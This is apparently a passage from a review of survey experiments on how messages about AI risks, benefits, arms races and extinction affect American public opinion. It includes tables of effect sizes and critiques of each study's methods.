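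Americans have heard much more about the AI race and its dangers since 2018, so the same texts might affect them differently today. Repeating the experiment in several countries, including China, would also show whether people there respond to such warnings as Americans do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) shows that a survey on this scale is possible. For that study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026 to compare their support for different military uses of AI.

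### Slogans and articles about AI in general

Other experiments have tested messages about whether AI is good or dangerous, without mentioning a rival country. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two one-sentence messages. The "social progress" message said that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" message said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey that the team also used to study media habits, and about 500 people received each version of the text.

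Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 among those who read the progress sentence, 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence and 2.50 in the control group. Neither group of readers differed clearly from the control group, but the difference between them was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues put it at 0.17 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the progress sentence would be more favourable to AI than a randomly chosen reader of the Pandora's box sentence about 55 per cent of the time.

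Respondents also saw pictures of home assistants, friendly robots or murderous machines from films, or no pictures. The pictures had no clear effect on their own but seemed to strengthen the effect of a matching sentence. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the progress sentence appeared with pictures of Siri and Amazon's Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, when the Pandora's box sentence appeared with villains from *The Terminator* and *The Avengers*. These are the extremes of sixteen combinations, so the gap probably overstates the effect of matching pictures.

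Before seeing the messages, all participants read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", which may also have influenced their answers. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions, and two of them made participants less inclined to describe AI as sentient or conscious.

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers asked Americans to read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI. The two articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. The final sample had 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in a control group that read only a definition.

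The table compares these effects with those of the shorter texts. Because the scales differ in length, the last column gives each change as a share of the whole scale.

| Message | Opinion measured | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of an arms race, against no text | Investing more in military AI | −0.17 | 4% |
| Pandora's box sentence, against no sentence | Support for AI | −0.09 (not significant) | 2% |
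| Progress sentence, against Pandora's box sentence | Support for AI | +0.18 | 4–5% |
| Article on benefits, against no article | Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | 4% |
| Article on risks, against no article | Whether benefits outweigh risks | −0.67 | 11% |

The risks article had nearly three times as large an effect as the benefits article. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale and lowered trust that science solves problems by 0.22, while the benefits article had no clear effect on either. Bad news may affect people more than good news, or the risks article may simply have been more persuasive.

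The experiment probably overstates the effect such an article would have in a newspaper, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it, while newspaper readers are free to skip articles. The exclusion is understandable, since people can't be influenced by a text they haven't read, but it also weakens the comparison with the control group, which had no article to skip and so kept its impatient members. If impatient people think differently about AI, removing them could account for some of the measured effect.

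Two German experiments published in 2026 suggest that a message's effect also depends on how people encounter it. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article, and those whose article stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose article stressed risk. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and the progress message affected their views only indirectly. It made people less afraid, and less fearful people judged AI more favourably. The evidence that fear influenced their judgment is weaker, because people were randomly assigned a message but not a level of fear. The researchers describe the overall effects as modest.

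### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of the 2023 statement on extinction feared that talk of AI ending humanity would distract people from harm that AI already does, such as a biased program rejecting a job applicant. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

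Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, so concern about one danger of AI does not seem to reduce concern about others. Participants still worried more about present harms than about extinction. This fits the surveys in which both researchers and the public name misuse more often than loss of control as their main worry.

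The result only partly answers the critics. Although people can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. An experiment on individual readers would not detect whether discussion of extinction displaces discussion of bias in hearings, budgets or headlines. To test that, researchers would need to count how often editors and legislators dealt with each topic before and after a prominent warning.

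### Which messages might move people to act

People who are concerned about AI do not necessarily sign petitions or write to their representatives, as campaigners need them to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

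The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, which, unlike ratings, forces respondents to choose between messages. Each respondent saw four of the messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different sets. A message chosen as most compelling about as often as least compelling scores around zero.

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. The order varied somewhat between groups. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

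Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They did not test these explanations. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can also lower the whole theme's score. A message about an AI therapist greatly lowered the mental health average, which was about zero without it.

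The method measures only how messages compare with each other. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition, one would still come last. Without a control group that saw no message, the test can't show whether the existential risk messages had a smaller effect than the others, had no effect, or put people off. Participants also had no chance to sign anything, so the winning messages are those that people found most compelling, which may not be the ones that would make them act.

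Participants in the paper's focus groups cared a great deal about employment, but they rarely connected it with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about jobs may therefore lead workers to retrain rather than put pressure on politicians.

Online search data provide some support for the theme of children. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero even after the open letters of 2023, but rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Other news in those weeks could have contributed, and a search does not show what the person wanted done. Most of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had reason to look for the most effective message, whichever it was.

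Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline about extinction can make people more worried about it and still be a poor way to get them to write to their representative. Such warnings could therefore increase the concern measured in polls without making AI more important to voters.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

An hour of discussion might change minds more than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

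About 180 people attended the event, and 89 could be matched across anonymous surveys taken before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
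|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. This pattern would fit the idea that arguments mainly persuade people who have not heard them before. The fall among the experts is based on only two people, so it is weak evidence. Attendees described their familiarity only after the event, and someone surprised by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known little.

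The study had no control group, so the talk may not have caused the whole rise. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to raise their answer when they see the same question again, even in an anonymous survey. The organisers could have measured the talk's effect by randomly choosing which applicants attended and also surveying the rest on the same evening. The study's two authors both took part in the event, one as speaker and the other as moderator.

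The audience had also chosen to come, and 93 per cent of them already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study can't show how the talk would affect people who would not choose to attend.

### Competing messages and lasting effects

Most people encounter arguments about AI alongside competing ones. Someone who reads Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's refusal in the same news story may keep their original view, or may agree with the man they already trust. Bingaman and colleagues had one group read both the progress sentence and the Pandora's box sentence. Its average was 2.55, between the averages of the groups that read only one. But each sentence on its own had such a small effect that the experiment could not show whether the two had cancelled each other out.

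These experiments also measured opinions within minutes of a single message, but Americans have heard the race narrative for years from presidents, company leaders and news stories. Repetition could turn a small effect into a large one, or people could stop paying attention after the first few times. Zhang and Dafoe proposed testing newspaper opinion pieces and videos, which might persuade people more than a short text.

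Testing whether these effects last would require far larger samples than these experiments used. The arms race experiment had about 500 people in each group, which gave it only about a two in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. If half of that effect wore off within a month, researchers would need roughly 2,700 people in each group, all answering a second time, to have a four in five chance of detecting the rest.
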